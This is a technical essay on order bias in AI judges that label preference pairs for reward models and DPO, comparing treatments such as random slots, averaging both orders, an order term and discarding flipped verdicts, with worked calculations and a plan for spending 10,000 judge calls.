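The harm is worse if a new model's response always comes first, because the reward model can then learn to favour that model's style. With this judge, the style could gain 0.896 points, the value of the order term b. A new response worse by 0.5 points would still win 60 percent of the time. With more labels, the reward model would only fit this error more closely, and reinforcement learning would then encourage the style wherever it appears. Randomising which response comes first prevents this and needs no extra comparisons.

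### Five treatments of a pair judged in both orders

If the judge sees the pair once in each order and the two verdicts are independent, A wins both times with probability 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent. B wins both times with probability 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent. The two verdicts disagree the remaining 56 percent of the time.

| Treatment | Pairs kept | A's average share of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Use one order at random | 100% | 60% |
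| Average the two orders | 100% | 60% |
| Correct with an order term | 100% | 62% |
| Record a flip as a tie | 100% | 60% |
| Discard the pair if the verdict flips | 44% | 73% |

The loss can accept a label q between 0 and 1, often called a soft label:

loss = −q log σ(gap) − (1 − q) log σ(−gap)

where the gap is A's score minus B's. Averaging two verdicts makes q equal to 1, ½ or 0, so it is the same as recording a flip as a tie. But a label of ½ isn't neutral in training. It pulls the two scores together, whereas discarding the pair leaves them alone. A program that drops ties before training has therefore switched from averaging to discarding.

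Averaging over the two orders works better if the judge reports probabilities, because 0.8 and 0.4 then always give 0.6, whereas two sampled verdicts can vary. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes this procedure in an early system that trained language models on AI preferences. Later work supports recording how strong a preference is. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a method built for soft labels consistently beat methods that used only a winner and a loser. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that weighting a weaker model's labels by its confidence raised win rates by an average of 4.7 percent over the best alternative. Neither result shows what averaging over orders contributes.

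An order term can also go directly into the loss, which makes it usable even when most pairs have only one verdict:

winner was first: loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + b)

winner was second: loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − b)

With b at 0.896 and the scores equal, a win from the second slot pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.71, and a win from the first slot does so with a strength of 0.29. This is reasonable because a response that wins despite the judge's bias gives better evidence of quality than one the bias favored. The developer should estimate b from a sample of swapped pairs, as before, then hold it fixed.

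### What discarding flips does to the data

Discarding flips looks like the cautious choice, since it keeps only verdicts that survive a swap. Let m be A's lead over B in log-odds without any order effect. Under the order-term model, with independent calls,

P(A wins both) = σ(m + b) × σ(m − b)

P(B wins both) = σ(−m − b) × σ(−m + b)

Because σ(t) / σ(−t) equals exp(t), dividing the first line by the second gives exp(m + b) × exp(m − b), or exp(2m). The order term cancels, but the margin doubles. In the worked case, odds of 32 to 12 give a log-odds of 0.98, twice the original 0.49. If a developer could keep the same proportion of every kind of pair, training DPO on these labels would be like halving β, which lets the model drift further from the reference.

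In practice the proportions change too. The share of pairs that survive is

cosh(m) / (cosh(m) + cosh(b))

where cosh(t) is the average of exp(t) and exp(−t). The next table applies this to the worked case and to a much more biased judge. On a set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* counted 794 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot both times and only one on which it chose the first slot both times. Its estimated order term was −2.35, which I treat as log-odds here; the sign doesn't affect how many pairs survive.

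| Better response's win rate without order effect | Kept if b is 0.90 | Kept if b is −2.35 | Better response's win rate among kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 16% | 50% |
| 73% | 52% | 23% | 88% |
| 88% | 72% | 42% | 98% |
| 95% | 88% | 66% | 99.8% |

The filter is more likely to keep a pair with an obvious winner than an evenly matched one, about twice as likely with the first judge and about four times as likely with the second. It still keeps some evenly matched pairs, and their labels are random even though they look like stable preferences.

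The doubling depends on the judge's calls being independent. At temperature zero, the judge's reaction to a given pair is fixed, so a verdict that flips when the two responses swap positions mostly shows that position outweighed that reaction. The share of pairs that survive and the win rate among them then depend on how the judge's reactions vary across prompts.

Studies disagree on whether losing close pairs harms training. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that a method designed to learn from close pairs beat all its baselines by about 6 percentage points on Llama-3-8B. In *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025), a mixture of pairs chosen for their difficulty gave better results than the same number of random pairs. But *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that choosing the pairs with the largest reward difference worked best for a model that handles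 images. These studies selected pairs by estimated difficulty or reward, not by whether a verdict flipped, so they are only indirect evidence about the filter.

### Training with shuffled and swapped responses

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, controlled for response order at three stages. Their system, Rubric-ARM, consists of two 8-billion-parameter models. One writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and the other, the judge, uses the list to compare two responses. Reinforcement learning rewards both models when the verdict matches a recorded preference. The researchers shuffled the order of the responses while training the judge.

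They then tested several judges on six benchmarks with the responses in one fixed order, in the reverse order and in random order. The table shows accuracy on PPE-IFEval, a test of instruction following, and the average range across all six benchmarks:

| Judge | PPE-IFEval, one order | PPE-IFEval, reversed | Average range, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 52.8% | 54.7% | 6.2 |
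| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 4.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 1.3 |

RRM-7B's accuracy on PPE-IFEval averaged 52.7 percent across the two orders, barely better than guessing, but testing only the favourable order would have given 75.8 percent. Rubric-ARM's accuracy hardly changed between orders, though verdicts that flipped in opposite directions could cancel out in these totals.

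Xu and colleagues attribute this stability partly to shuffling. They never trained Rubric-ARM with the slots fixed, so their experiments can't confirm that. Rubric-RM, an earlier system that learned by imitating examples, already had a range of only 2.5 points. The judges also differ in training data and method.

The other two uses of order control were in training another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on Rubric-ARM's verdicts. For DPO, the researchers kept a pair only if the verdict was the same in both orders. The model's average score on two tests of general helpfulness, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, rose from 41.0 to 51.7, compared with 48.6 when Rubric-RM supplied the labels. For reinforcement learning, they compared each new response with a standard one in both orders and gave it a reward of 1 if it won both times, ½ if it won once and 0 if it never won. This raised the average on a different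 set of tests from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1 supplied the reward. Rubric-ARM produced the larger gain in both cases, but it is also a more accurate judge, so these results don't measure the value of filtering pairs or averaging over the two orders.

A developer can also train a judge directly for consistency. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes work by Whitehouse and colleagues that rewards a judge for being right and for giving the same verdict when the two responses are swapped.

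### Filtering by a judge's own correct answers

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter filter to a judge of responses about images. They made pairs of responses with a presumed winner, for example by inserting errors into a caption. The judge, an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama, compared each pair in both orders. The researchers kept its reasoning only when it picked the presumed winner both times, trained the judge on that reasoning, and repeated the process.

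Over four rounds, accuracy rose from 38.3 to 53.8 percent on VL-RewardBench and from 49.9 to 53.9 percent on Multimodal RewardBench. The share of data that passed the filter grew from 19 to 43 percent. Random guessing would be right in both orders 25 percent of the time, so the initial 19 percent may reflect a strong slot preference, though other selection steps could also have lowered it.

The researchers did not do a run without the both-orders condition, but another comparison shows that the amount of data that survives the filter matters. For questions with short answers, they chose presumed winners either by majority vote among the model's own answers or by the known correct answer. Majority voting produced a better judge, partly because more of its pairs survived. Cutting its data set to the same size as the other reduced this advantage. A developer who tests order filtering should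 therefore compare data sets of equal size as well as data sets that took the same number of calls to produce.

### Filtering with a reward model

A developer who inherits a data set may have no record of which response was in which slot and no access to the original judge. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked five public preference data sets with a separate reward model that scores each response on its own. In four of them, the response labelled better received the higher score in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs.

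This doesn't mean that 20 to 30 percent of the labels are wrong. If the labels and the reward model each made independent mistakes on 15 percent of pairs, they would disagree on about 25 percent. A disagreement also doesn't show whether presentation order caused the mistake.

The researchers then built a new set called UltraMix. Their first version kept pairs with well-written prompts where the reward model agreed with the label and scored the winner highly. They later added more mathematics, code and instruction-following pairs. The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks after DPO:

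| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO, the best existing set | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| First filtered version (170,000 pairs) | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| Final UltraMix (190,000 pairs) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

UltraMix is 30 percent smaller than TuluDPO and did better on all eight models tested. But the first filtered version gained only 0.2 points over TuluDPO on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen, and it did worse on two of the other six models. Most of the improvement came with the added pairs, so the balance of tasks probably mattered more than removing disputed labels. The filter also carries over any bias in the reward model. If that model scores long answers higher, the filter will keep labels that favour them.

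### A judge with a built-in order bias

Xia and colleagues come closest to a controlled test, because they built the order bias into the judge themselves. They trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The AI judge was a sentiment classifier, modified to choose the review listed first whenever the two reviews' probabilities of being positive differed by less than 0.5. Its verdicts matched those of a more accurate "gold" classifier on 63 percent of pairs.

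The correction requires trusted labels for some pairs, here 20 percent of the data, which the gold classifier labels. The biased judge labels these pairs too, and the developer calculates the loss with each set of labels. The difference between the two losses estimates how much the judge's errors distort the loss, and the developer subtracts it from the loss on the AI-labelled data. Weights adjust for differences between the trusted pairs and the rest. The correction needs more trusted labels when the judge disagrees with them more often.

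| Training labels | Average sentiment score | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and AI labels, uncorrected | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Trusted and AI labels, corrected | 95.6% | 86.8% |
| All trusted labels | 97.5% | 89.9% |

The starting model's average score was 51.9 percent. The correction closed just over half the gap in win rate between the uncorrected mixture and fully trusted labels. The stated margins of about one point account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

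Even the uncorrected labels worked fairly well, although only about 70 percent of them can have matched the gold classifier. This is to be expected if the order errors acted as noise. Both reviews in an AI-labelled pair came from the same model, so neither position consistently held reviews from a better source. The order errors would probably have done more damage if one source had always come first.

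The experiment isolates the effect of the correction, but the correction relies on trusted labels rather than swapping. The gap between the first and last rows also includes the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Swapping the reviews would have revealed which verdicts the added rule decided, because in those cases the judge would choose whichever review came first both times. Discarding those pairs would leave only the classifier's own choices on clear cases.

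Trusted labels can correct errors that swapping can't. In a second task, Xia and colleagues made the judge favour longer summaries and used Claude Haiku 5.5 in place of human labellers. The correction raised the trained model's win rate against reference summaries from 71.8 to 74.6 percent, compared with 81.6 percent when all the labels were trusted. With trusted labels on only 5 percent of the data, the correction raised the win rate from 67.1 to 69.5 percent.

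None of these experiments trains a model on the same pairs with and without order control. Xu and colleagues, who studied rubric order, also left the effect on training to future work. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same pairs, each using verdicts from fixed slots, random slots, averaged orders or filtered orders. It would repeat each run with different random seeds and evaluate the trained models against labels that the judge did not produce.

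### Learning from preferences that form a cycle

Order control can't help if the judge's preferences don't fit a single scale. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the three responses' scores are equal, so the reward model learns nothing from these labels.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), introduced by Azar and colleagues, trains a model to maximise the chance that its response beats one from the reference model, minus a penalty for drifting from that model. This requires a win probability for each pair but no score for each response.

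If the reference model writes A 60 percent of the time and B and C 20 percent each, the chances of beating one of its responses are

A: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 50 percent

B: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 42 percent

C: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 58 percent

IPO therefore shifts the model towards C, which beats the reference model's most common response. But the cycle remains, so if the developer later makes the new model the reference, B becomes more attractive because it beats C.

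Xia and colleagues also developed a corrected version of IPO, but we can learn little about cycles from their results, because the gold classifier in the film-review task gives each review one score, which makes the trusted preferences transitive. The correction raised IPO's win rate from 70.2 to 73.5 percent, well below the 86.8 percent of corrected DPO. Adding another term based only on the trusted labels raised IPO's win rate to 86.8 percent too, though that term also weakens the penalty for drifting. These figures are no reason to abandon the Bradley-Terry loss when a single scale exists.

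### Comparing the protocols

A dash in the table means that none of these studies tested the protocol's effect on a trained model.

| Protocol or check | Error addressed | Extra calls | Evidence on AI judges | Evidence on trained models | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slots | One source always in the same slot | None | Cai and colleagues found that unbalanced slots distort scores that ignore order | Rubric-ARM uses them, without a fixed-slot comparison | Single labels stay noisy |
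| Averaging both orders | Order effect on a pair | One per pair | The median judge keeps 93% of its sensitivity | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* uses it, without isolating it | Shrinks margins when bias is strong |
| Discarding flips | Order effect on a pair | One per pair | The number of flips varies greatly between judges | Rubric-ARM and Lin and colleagues use it, without an unfiltered run | Loses close pairs and exaggerates margins |
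| Order term | Order effect, even with unbalanced slots | A swapped sample | Scores for 21 judges stayed stable with few swapped copies | – | One value may not fit every pair |
| "No preference" option | Forced preferences | None | Strict prompts turn some correct verdicts into ties | – | Hides small differences |
| Identical pairs | Preferences with no basis | One or two per pair | Judges that pass on exact copies can fail on reworded ones | – | Equal but different texts are hard to validate |
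| Fresh call for each pair | Carryover | None, but more tokens | Earlier verdicts in a batch shift later ones | – | Leaves order effects within the pair |
| Repeated calls | Random variation | One per repeat | Eleven calls usually find a judge's typical verdict | – | Repeats steady mistakes |
| Closed triads | Lack of a single scale | Three to six per prompt | Two older judges were intransitive in 4 to 23% of cases | – | Misses a consistent bias |
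| Panel of different models | One model's mistakes | One per added judge | Weighting judges by discrimination improved rankings | – | Shared mistakes survive |
| Trusted labels | Any bias that they reveal | One per trusted pair, plus labelling | They correct a judge's overall win rate | Xia and colleagues improved DPO in three tasks | Expensive, and only as good as the labels |

Randomizing the slots and using a fresh call for each verdict are the easiest practices to recommend, because they prevent known errors without requiring more verdicts. Whether to swap every pair or judge more pairs depends on the judge.

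### How to spend 10,000 calls

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 calls. The simplest plan is to judge 10,000 pairs once each, in random order. An alternative is to judge fewer pairs and include some checks:

| Use | Calls |
|---|---|
| 4,500 ordinary pairs in both orders | 9,000 |
| 100 prompts with three responses, every pair in both orders | 600 |
| 100 identical or equally good pairs in both orders | 200 |
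| 200 repeats in the same order | 200 |

The second plan provides 4,800 training pairs, including 300 from the closed triads. To compare the plans, suppose the calls are independent and the better response in every pair would win 62 percent of the time without an order effect. One measure of the evidence is the number of right labels minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the square root of the total number of labels. That square root is the typical size of the difference when labels are assigned by coin toss.

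For the judge with rates of 80 and 40 percent, the first plan gives 6,000 right labels and 4,000 wrong ones. The lead of 2,000 is 20 times the chance spread of 100. In the second plan, 1,536 pairs favour the better response in both orders and 576 favour the worse one. The lead of 960 is 21 times the chance spread of 46. The same calculation with the order terms from *BayesJudge* gives:

| Judge | Order term | 10,000 pairs once | 4,800 pairs in both orders |
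|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 24 | 23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 22 | 22 |
| Worked case | 0.90 | 20 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 8 | 13 |

The plans are nearly equal for the first three judges. Swapping is clearly better for the last judge, although a less biased judge would be better still.

These figures overstate the second plan's value, because real verdicts on the same pair are seldom independent. If a judge with no order bias always repeated its verdict, the second call would add nothing, and the second plan would score 17 and the first 24. Ten thousand pairs also cover more prompts and more kinds of response. Most of the budget should therefore go to new pairs when the judge has little order bias.

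The checks can reveal large problems but not small ones. If none of the 100 equal pairs produced a stable preference, the true rate could still be almost 4 percent. The triads provide less evidence than their number suggests, because for the worked judge, with three responses one unit of log-odds apart, only about 20 of the 100 would have consistent verdicts on all three pairs. Noise would produce fewer than one cycle among those 20 on average, so three or more would justify investigation.

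The developer can measure the order effect before choosing a plan. The checks take 1,000 calls, and judging 300 ordinary pairs in both orders takes another 600. If the order effect is small, the developer can use each of the remaining 8,400 calls on a new pair, which makes 8,700 training pairs with the first 300. If it is large, the developer can judge every remaining pair in both orders or use those calls on a different judge.
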